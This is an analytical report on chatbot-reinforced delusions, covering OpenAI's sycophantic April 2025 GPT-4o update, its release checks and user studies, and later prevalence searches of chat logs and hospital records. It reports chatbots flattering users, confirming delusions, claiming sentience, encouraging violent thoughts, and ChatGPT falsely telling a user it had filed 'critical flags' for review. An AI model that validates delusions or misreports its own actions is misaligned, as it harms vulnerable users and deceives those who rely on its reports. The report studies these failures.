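1. **What did people know before the deaths became public?** The neglect view needs warnings or test results specific enough to act on. If developers had only general unease about lonely users, it is harder to blame them for missing delusions in particular.
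2. **What does searching find?** Developers can run automated searches of stored conversations, and hospitals can search their records. If such searches turn up many cases that no relative or reporter had noticed, then extreme cases were not the only route to discovery. If they turn up few, the rarity view gains.
3. **Does breadth imply extremes?** The alarm view depends on a yes. A single realistic way of shifting many people's beliefs without driving anyone into crisis would refute it.
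4. **Can researchers measure small shifts in ordinary users?** The necessity view is wrong if a well-designed experiment can detect an effect that the people affected neither notice nor mind. Such experiments could also test the rarity view, by establishing whether users with no special vulnerability change at all.

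## What developers' checks and warnings showed before the deaths were known

Some of OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong with a new version of ChatGPT before the company released it in April 2025. OpenAI had no test for the problem, and the results of its existing tests supported the release. It withdrew the version within days and published a detailed account of the mistake, and employees later told reporters more. These accounts, along with some older warnings and two studies of users, give a fair picture of what OpenAI knew, or could have known, before the deaths became public.

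### The release checks of April 2025

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated its personality and helpfulness several times over the following year. Each update combined many small changes to training that engineers had first tested one by one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each candidate update then went through offline evaluations, safety evaluations, A/B tests and spot checks by experts.

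In an offline evaluation, staff score the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, without involving users. These sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The April candidate generally did well, including on the sets that tested behaviour, but no set was broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but a test for it was still in development.

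The safety evaluations could block a release, but OpenAI aimed them mostly at malicious users. Staff checked whether the model would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how it answered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. A man who asks whether his formula will change physics is not malicious and mentions neither suicide nor health. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly used those results to track progress rather than to block a release.

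In the A/B test, a small number of users received the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The rate of return had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. So OpenAI did follow users beyond a single conversation, but to learn whether they returned. Users can keep returning to a chatbot that harms them, and researchers who later searched conversation logs found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that distorted their beliefs.

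Only the spot checks produced a warning. In these checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk with each candidate model at length and judge how it behaves. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries remembered a sharper warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found the model off, too eager to prolong the conversation and extravagant in its praise of users. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

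Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem among themselves but never recorded it as a test result. But if the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the fault before the release. The company went ahead because users in the A/B test had responded well, and a week later it called the decision wrong.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, was fairly forgiving of OpenAI's decision. He estimated that the company had hundreds of signals to check before the release, nearly all of them good, and researchers are used to trusting a score over a hunch. He attributed the episode to errors in training and evaluation, and rejected the suspicion, common among his colleagues, that OpenAI had wanted a flattering chatbot. People who train chatbot behaviour had told him they were not thinking about retaining users. That may well be true of the trainers, but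 the product team measured retention, and its measurements counted in favour of the release.

### Why the update flattered users

In training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this was widespread.

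Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that high scores from this model were too easy to get. When a chatbot can earn reward in several ways, training tends to find the easiest. He also cites a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. In ChatGPT, someone who asks about their own business plan is also the one who rates the answer, and they have a stake in the plan that a stranger would not.

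Researchers had described the underlying problem, sycophancy, well before 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found sycophancy in all of them. They also examined existing data on human preferences and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched their views. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

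People do not always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three large collections of human preferences and found that the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Pressure toward agreement therefore seems to depend on the subject and the user. This helps explain the A/B test's failure, since an average over all conversations can look good even when a few kinds of conversation go badly.

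### Two sycophantic versions and one protest

The April update, which employees called HH, replaced GG, a version from late March. OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. ChatGPT's most vocal users complained at once. One of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring GG, which took about 24 hours.

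The users in the A/B test either noticed nothing wrong or didn't mind, so this episode is weaker evidence that users notice sycophancy than people often assume. The complaints came from a smaller group who posted examples online. In the best known example, the person who asked about the café knew the idea was bad and wanted to see whether ChatGPT would admit it. Someone who sincerely believes in his discovery can't test the chatbot this way, because he takes its praise to be correct.

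Altman said that GG was sycophantic too, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no comparable protest when it first appeared or when it returned. GG's flattery may have been milder. Users may also have missed it because they compared GG with HH, or because GG brought real improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Nobody compared the two in an experiment, so these explanations are hard to separate.

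Withdrawing HH, the version that users ridiculed, did not remove the behaviour that fed delusions, so GG cannot be assumed to have been harmless. HH was the default for only a few days. Emails about cosmic secrets had reached Altman in March, before HH existed. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) dates Allan Brooks's delusion about his mathematical formula to May 2025, when OpenAI had already withdrawn HH.

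The contrast between HH and GG supports a limited form of the necessity view. Users noticed when an abrupt change made ChatGPT's praise ridiculous, but they seem to have tolerated a weaker form of the same behaviour. A developer that waits for complaints will therefore learn about abrupt changes but may miss the weaker behaviour.

But OpenAI was not relying on complaints in GG's case, because its chief executive had said publicly that the recent updates were too sycophantic. The company restored GG anyway, since going back to an earlier version would have meant losing the gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI was choosing between known qualities of the product, which fits the neglect view better. It did begin adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and it promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. In August 2025 it replaced the default model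 with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatric Times (2025) reported that month that the company had acknowledged its chatbot was "too agreeable".

### What OpenAI looked for in conversations

In early 2025, OpenAI searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, all of which involve wrongdoing by the user. The safety evaluations were also weighted toward misuse. Neither the searches nor the evaluations covered users who had done nothing wrong and were being harmed through a friendly conversation.

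In late 2024 OpenAI's researchers had an AI model search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion. The model made about 36 million classifications, and no person had to read the conversations. The company had the technical means to run a similar search for signs of delusion, although someone would first have had to decide what those signs were.

By November 2025 OpenAI was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Someone may then have to act on the conversations found. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that went through millions of ChatGPT messages and couldn't keep up with the disturbing ones.

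Users could also report harm themselves. When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the matter to OpenAI. It replied that it would escalate the conversation and later said it had submitted "multiple critical flags". This was false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to request a human review.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff. He described severe psychological effects, offered his full transcripts and warned that others might not escape in time. Support sent him instructions for changing the name that ChatGPT used for him. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. Support then told him that chatbots can make mistakes and encouraged him to give bad replies a thumbs-down. He wrote again with more detail but still received no sign that anyone with authority had read his report. OpenAI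 had received a clear first-hand account of a chatbot-reinforced delusion and answered it with routine product advice. Adler is sympathetic to the support staff, who handle a huge number of questions and often lack the training to deal with a crisis.

### Warnings from 2020 to 2023

OpenAI had faced a related problem five years earlier with Replika, a companion app that used its language model. Many users fell in love with their companions, according to Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI. Use of the app boomed during the pandemic, which led OpenAI's safety and policy researchers to look at it more closely. Users showed signs of a troubling dependence when Replika began charging for erotic messages.

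OpenAI employees argued about companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Some, including Gretchen Krueger, thought it risky to let Replika use the company's technology. Others said that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. The ban did not address emotional dependence, which can develop without sexual content and which ChatGPT later made possible on a much larger scale.

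Early in 2023, Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot made threats, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. OpenAI's staff then discussed how a "misaligned" model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might manipulate people. Bing's lapses were an early sign that a chatbot could behave much worse in a long conversation than in a short one. They were easy to notice because the chatbot was hostile or absurd. ChatGPT's problems in 2025 were harder to notice because it was pleasant and the users it affected most had no wish to complain.

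Researchers warned about sycophancy itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the idea of "sycophant models" to a researcher writing in 2021. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and some AI experts were astonished that OpenAI had none three years later. This is good evidence for the neglect view because a competitor had already treated sycophancy as something to measure.

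In a common test for sycophancy, the tester asks a question with a known answer, suggests a wrong answer or objects to the right one, and counts how often the model gives way. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, applied such tests to 13 versions of openly available models, from the raw model to the finished product. All the raw models already deferred to claims in the prompt. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from the raw models but present in every version that had gone through further training. A developer can check for this second habit by comparing its model before and after the training it controls. Nobody had this result in 2025, though anyone with access to the models could have looked for it.

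Tests with known answers only partly measure whether a model will reinforce a delusion. A model might correctly insist that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still tell a user that his theory of time deserves to be taken seriously. The tests would miss the second response because no answer key covers the theory. Delusions also tended to develop over hundreds of exchanges, whereas these tests take only a few.

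### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Advanced voice mode led to OpenAI's first study of ChatGPT's effect on users' emotional well-being. The feature, announced in May 2024, let users speak with the chatbot and hear it sigh and pause for breath. Some outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study both ordinary use and a group of recruited participants. They published the results in March 2025.

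*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the study of ordinary use. Each day the researchers added the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in advanced voice mode to a group of heavy users, which they compared with a random sample of the feature's users. An AI model classified the conversations using 25 questions, such as whether the user was seeking comfort or whether the chatbot used a pet name. The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a short survey, 1,743 of them from heavy users.

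The survey found only small differences between the groups, but in the conversations a small share of users showed the signs much more often than the rest. Phang and colleagues looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. For most of the 25 questions, most of these users showed the relevant sign rarely or never. Among the top tenth it appeared regularly, and for a few users it appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers warned that effects on so small a group "may not be noticeable when averaging or sampling across the whole platform". About a month later, OpenAI relied on averages from an A/B test to approve HH.

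*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice), which made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

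Voice made less difference than the researchers had expected. At average levels of use, people in the voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those in the text group, but the advantage faded with heavier use. The amount of use predicted these outcomes better. In a statistical model that adjusted for initial scores, age and gender, longer daily use was associated with more loneliness (a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), less contact with others (−0.05, on a scale from 0 to 5), more dependence (0.10, from 1 to 5) and more problematic use (0.04, from 1 to 5). Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in social contact, so time spent accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that change.

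These figures do not show that heavy use harmed anyone. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk, and those who had less social contact at the start tended to talk slightly more. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the changes over the month could have been due to the season. Participants reported their own feelings, and only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. The OpenAI employees who doubted its rigour had reason to. It is less clear that their doubts justified shelving the break reminder, which took little effort and carried little risk.

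The trial was poorly suited to finding delusions. None of its four outcomes concerned what participants believed. They used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Brooks's conversation lasted 300 hours over less than a month, or more than ten hours a day. The trial was also far too small. If Scott Alexander's estimate of one severe case per 100,000 people a year is roughly right, fewer than 0.001 cases would be expected among 981 people in a month.

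The study of ordinary use came closer to detecting delusions. One of its 25 questions was whether the chatbot claimed to be sentient, and users who became deluded commonly believed that ChatGPT was conscious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that heavy users' conversations sometimes turned to AI consciousness. But the researchers were studying emotional attachment, and none of the questions was about whether the user had lost touch with reality.

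### Whether any of the signals pointed to delusions

Adler later checked Brooks's transcript with some of the tools that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT and released to the public. More than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, as Futurism reported, and more than 90 per cent affirmed that he was unique. Neither category is among the 25 questions, so both presumably come from a larger set of 53 that the researchers applied only to conversations from the trial. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

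Adler's test shows that detection was possible, but not that it would have been easy. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that he ran the tools afterwards on a sample of 200 messages, and he already knew that the conversation was delusional. To use the tools as an alarm, OpenAI would also have needed to know how often they flag harmless conversations. ChatGPT also agrees steadily with a student whose homework is correct, and people often want encouragement from it. OpenAI called the research a first step and did not commit to using the tools.

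The table sets out the main signals that OpenAI received and what it did about them before September 2025.

| Signal | OpenAI's response | What it revealed about delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Distress among Replika users, 2020–21 | Parted with Replika; prohibited adult content | Nothing directly; the concern was dependence |
| Bing's threats and declarations of love, 2023 | Internal discussion | That long conversations could go wrong |
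| Research on sycophancy, 2021–23 | Discouraged it in the Model Spec; no release test before May 2025 | A likely cause, but no effect on users |
| Emails to Altman and others, March 2025 | Altman asked deputies to investigate | Users' own accounts of cosmic revelations |
| Studies with MIT, March 2025 | Set aside the break reminder for months | Signs of attachment among heavy users |
| Testers' doubts about HH, April 2025 | Released HH | Nothing directly; the concern was tone and flattery |
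| Public ridicule of HH, April 2025 | Withdrew HH within days | Nothing directly; the concern was flattery |
| Brooks's messages to support, 2025 | Generic replies | An explicit description of a delusion |

OpenAI responded fastest to public ridicule, which had little to do with delusions. Only the emails and Brooks's messages described delusions, and both reached the company because users chose to write, without a death having to occur first. On this evidence, the strict form of the necessity view is wrong, and the neglect view is largely right about sycophancy, which OpenAI could have measured years earlier.

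The neglect view has less support for delusions. Before the deaths became public, OpenAI is not known to have run any test or study that measured whether users were coming to believe false things. The people who wrote to the company were also far from typical. Brooks had spent weeks convinced that the world depended on him, and the emails came from people who thought a chatbot was explaining the universe to them. Users who had become only slightly surer of a mistaken idea would have had no reason to write, and OpenAI's checks would not have found them.

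## What conversation logs and hospital records showed once they were searched

From October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of searching their users' conversations for signs of distorted thinking. Hospitals in Denmark and Tennessee searched their patients' notes, and a Stanford-led team analysed the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. Together these searches come closest to measuring how common the problem is. All of them were published after the press had begun covering the subject.

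### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A user can belong to more than one of these groups.

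Based on more than 800 million weekly users, the technology newsletter Platformer calculated that the psychosis and mania percentage amounts to 560,000 people a week. The same calculation gives 1.2 million for suicidal planning.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to identifying sensitive conversations and had outside clinicians review its definitions. The mental health guide also covers isolated delusions, which the company treats as a less severe signal. But OpenAI began with psychosis and mania, and the published figure of 0.07 per cent refers to emergencies. A search for emergencies might not have flagged Allan Brooks, who spent weeks writing lucidly about a formula that did not work, so the figure may leave out many people with chatbot-reinforced delusions. It also includes people whose psychosis has nothing to do with ChatGPT.

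The estimate also dates from October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default model and updated its successor to respond better to people in distress. It therefore can't show how many users were in trouble that spring, when Sam Altman received the emails about cosmic secrets. A year later, psychiatrists in Tennessee still relied on it as a comparison for their own results.

### False alarms in a search for something rare

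Even a very accurate search produces many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 700 of every million users (0.07 per cent) are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and that the search flags 90 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.9 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, it would flag 630 who are in crisis and about 1,000 who are not.

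| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 flagged users, about 39 per cent, are in crisis. The others might include a novelist writing a paranoid character or a woman describing her brother's symptoms. Treating the share of users flagged as the prevalence would give 0.16 per cent, more than twice the true figure.

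OpenAI did not publish its system's sensitivity or specificity with its estimate of 0.07 per cent, or say whether it had corrected the figure for false alarms. If that figure is simply the share of users whom the system flagged, the true number of users in crisis depends heavily on the system's specificity. To use invented accuracy figures as an example, a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.99 per cent would mean that about 530,000 weekly users were in crisis. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 99.95 per cent, the number would be about 180,000. OpenAI acknowledged in general terms that it had to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

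### Anthropic's search for distorted beliefs

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examined what the chatbot contributed to the conversation as well as the state of the user. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They used Clio, a tool from 2024 in which language models read the conversations and give the researchers only counts and summaries of groups.

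A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three measures. "Reality distortion potential" was the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs. The other two covered users who handed their moral judgments to Claude and users who handed it their personal decisions.

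Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The grade covered conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information, so it did not necessarily mean that the user was deluded. Fabrication probably accounted for the smaller share, because when the researchers grouped the moderate and severe conversations by type of problem, sycophantic validation was the most common and outright fabrication was rare.

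Some of the groups closely resemble the cases in the press. In one, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. In most groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The researchers did not need a bereaved parent to unlock a phone to find these conversations. Claude had also received much less press attention than ChatGPT.

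Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief, because a conversation can carry a risk without changing anyone's mind. They found such signs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720. Some of these users had ended relationships, moved house or confronted the people they suspected. Most still believed what Claude had confirmed. The researchers consider 0.048 per cent a likely lower bound, because a user who acts on a false belief may never tell the chatbot.

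#### How users rated these conversations

The researchers separately analyzed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average on all three measures. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Where users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, approval was well below average, often because they regretted what they had done. One group of users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

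Users therefore tended to rate harmful conversations poorly when they recognised the harm and favourably when they did not. This is the best evidence yet for the necessity view's premise that users like the replies that harm them. But only some users give ratings, and each rating applied to a whole conversation, which might have pleased the user for other reasons. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply.

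In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any one cause. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase was spread over several months. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or a different kind of user may have begun to leave ratings. A shift toward riskier topics explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics.

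#### Milder cases, and the limits of the grades

The study also found much milder cases. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were graded moderate or severe on at least one of the three measures, as were about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. The beliefs at risk were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. For example, Claude might assure a user that her former boyfriend is clearly a narcissist. She has no delusion, and her case will never reach a court. Amanda, who spent four months asking ChatGPT about a reluctant boyfriend, was a similar case.

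However, the grades are rough. In a check against human graders, more than 95 per cent of the model's grades fell within one level of the human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a conversation that a person graded moderate and the model graded severe would count as agreement. Moderate conversations are more common than severe ones, so a few such mistakes could noticeably inflate the severe figure. On the other hand, the first screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise and expect the rates to differ for other companies' chatbots.

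For privacy reasons, they also examined each conversation separately, so they could miss harm that builds up over many conversations, as Li and colleagues warned. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gives an example in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* A colleague's patient, who worries a lot about her health, describes an ache to ChatGPT and receives sensible reassurance. She does this 20 times a day, which may be making her anxiety worse.

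OpenAI has since given ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety-related context so that it can recognise risks that emerge only over time. The company describes this as a difficult, long-term challenge. The work has so far focused on self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out a user who holds false beliefs about physics and is happy with them.

### What clinicians had written down

Hospital records have an advantage over conversation logs because a trained person has met the patient. But a search of the records can find only what that person thought worth recording.

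Østergaard's group found the 38 Danish patients among 53,974 who had contact with psychiatric services in one region between September 2022 and 12 June 2025. The researchers searched 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested at their request. PsyPost reports that the search found 181 notes on 126 patients, which two researchers read independently before settling their disagreements by discussion. They judged that a chatbot might have harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions were the largest category, with 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as to understand a diagnosis or feel less lonely.

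Mentions of chatbots in the notes increased over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology. Nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots, and the researchers say their numbers do not measure the rate of harm.

In the American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-related keywords in the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. Of the patients whose notes contained these keywords, 73 had a diagnosed psychotic disorder. According to the notes, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 of the 73, or 0.013 per cent of all the patients. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no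 recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for harmless things such as recipes.

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with only 3 of the 17 whose chatbot use was harmless and 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that clinicians have more reason to ask new patients what they have been doing lately than patients they have treated for years, and so are more likely to hear about the chatbot.

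Of the 28 patients with a first psychotic episode, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. In six more, they judged that the AI had become the object of the delusion. They based these judgments on notes, using a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

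Bergson and colleagues also point out that 24 of the 28 interactions appear in notes written after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence against that model, because more than half of the study period came after the release, and both chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of chatbots were growing. Only 15 of the 28 records name ChatGPT, whose default model changed in August 2025. The researchers say their design cannot establish causation.

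Individual clinicians' tallies suggest that the notes miss many cases. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that a psychologist at Vanderbilt had seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. The search found four times as many in the whole medical center over more than three years. The psychologist may specialise in such patients, or may ask about chatbots more often than colleagues do. The same article mentions a forensic psychiatrist in California who evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in one year and found that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them.

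### Nineteen long conversations

The Stanford-led team instead started with people already known to have been harmed. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 users for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a total of 391,562 messages, or about 20,000 per person. Some users answered a public survey, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated.

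The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model then applied the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. To check the model's coding, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves. The model's agreement with the researchers was 0.566, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.613 on a similar scale, which suggests that the categories are blurry.

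More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. The study's design makes it impossible to tell whether the affection prolonged the conversations or whether people who talk for longer become more affectionate.

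Even in these severe cases, only 15.5 per cent of the users' own messages showed delusional thinking, so a reviewer who picked one at random would usually see no sign of it.

These percentages describe the conversations of 19 people, not how common such conversations are. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion, and they had no comparison group of untroubled users. It is therefore hard to know how unusual 80 per cent is, since a chatbot may flatter those users too. The researchers did not design their codes to detect delusional conversations in general.

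### Why the rates cannot be compared

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency | Users active in one week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | The same signs | Messages | 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe reality distortion potential | Conversations over eight days | 0.076% |
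| Østergaard's group | Any possible harm from a chatbot | Psychiatric patients over 33 months | 0.070% |
| Østergaard's group | Delusions only | The same patients | 0.020% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Psychosis that chatbot use had worsened | Mental health patients over 40 months | 0.013% |

OpenAI's two figures describe the same signs in the same product but differ by a factor of seven because one counts users and the other counts messages. A user counts once however many messages he sends, and most messages from a person in crisis may look ordinary. Neither figure can be converted into a share of conversations without knowing how many conversations each user has. The length of the period also affects the count. A person who is psychotic for one month of the year appears in about four of OpenAI's 52 weekly counts, but would appear once in a hospital study covering the whole year.

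Bergson and colleagues nevertheless write that their 0.013 per cent "converges with" OpenAI's estimates of 0.07 per cent of users and 0.01 per cent of messages. It is close only to the share of messages, which is not comparable because their figure counts patients. It is about a fifth of the share of users. Even a close match would be weak evidence of agreement. The Danish study's 38 patients come to 0.070 per cent, the same as OpenAI's figure for users, but they include people with eating disorders and obsessions.

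If the two measurements counted the same thing, the hospital rate should be far higher, because psychosis is much more common among people receiving mental health care than among ChatGPT users overall. A similar or lower rate probably means that the hospital notes miss most cases, that the chatbot did not harm most of the users OpenAI flagged, or both.

Bergson and colleagues also describe their figure as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. They counted only patients with that diagnosis as cases, but they divided by everyone in mental health care rather than by the number of people with psychosis. If, hypothetically, one patient in 20 had the diagnosis, the 28 cases would be 0.26 per cent of that group, 20 times the published rate.

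#### Flagged users and cases in the press

The 560,000 users a week outnumber the nearly 50 crises that the New York Times had found by November 2025 by about 11,000 to one, but that ratio is probably not a good measure of how much the press missed.

A detection rate would divide the known cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion by all such cases. This ratio does not, because OpenAI counted signs of psychosis or mania whatever their cause and however ChatGPT responded. A man with schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT that his neighbours are poisoning him is among the 560,000 even if ChatGPT disagrees and suggests that he call his doctor. The newspaper's cases also included crises other than psychosis, and they came from many months, while OpenAI's count covered one week.

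In UCSF Magazine, Sarma describes a patient of his who takes many showers when a manic episode begins. The showers do not cause the mania, and heavy chatbot use may likewise be a symptom of psychosis. Alternatively, the chatbot may worsen an episode that would have happened anyway, or bring it on sooner. UCSF is asking patients for their chat logs so that researchers can compare them with the patients' clinical condition. The comparison could begin to distinguish these possibilities, which neither logs nor medical notes can do alone.

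Anthropic's measure is more useful for estimating a detection rate because it is based on what the chatbot did. If ChatGPT confirmed delusions at even a hundredth of Claude's rate of severe reality distortion potential, it would do so about 760 times in every 100 million conversations, or one day's use. The press could have found only a tiny share of these. But this estimate applies a rate measured on Claude to another company's product, and many of the conversations would have left the user with no lasting belief.

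### Whether the searches could have come first

Since the searches worked once people tried them, the neglect view now depends on whether anyone would have known earlier what to search for.

In the Stanford-led study, Moore and colleagues consulted standard psychiatric questionnaires but built their codes largely by reading the logs of people who had already been harmed. Known cases also prompted the work at Vanderbilt. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that clinicians turned to the records after seeing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions. Because these cases were patients in a clinic rather than deaths in the news, doctors could have raised this alarm without press coverage.

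The developers relied less on particular cases when choosing their categories. Psychiatrists had described the signs of psychosis and mania long before chatbots existed. OpenAI was already searching conversations for signs of emotion in late 2024 and could have asked psychiatrists for a list. Anthropic's study used a tool also from 2024, and its three measures come from a general theory of how people lose control of their beliefs and choices. Sharma and colleagues chose their additional risk factors, such as vulnerability and emotional attachment, partly because these stood out in a first look at real conversations. Still, they cite reports of delusions as one reason for the study, and the example in their definition of the severe grade is a delusion about a government plot.

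A developer in 2024 could have listed hundreds of ways a chatbot might harm people, and the published cases showed which ones were worth searching for. That is the strongest argument here for the view that detection required extreme cases. But psychosis would have been an obvious entry near the top of the list, and Østergaard had named it in print in November 2023.

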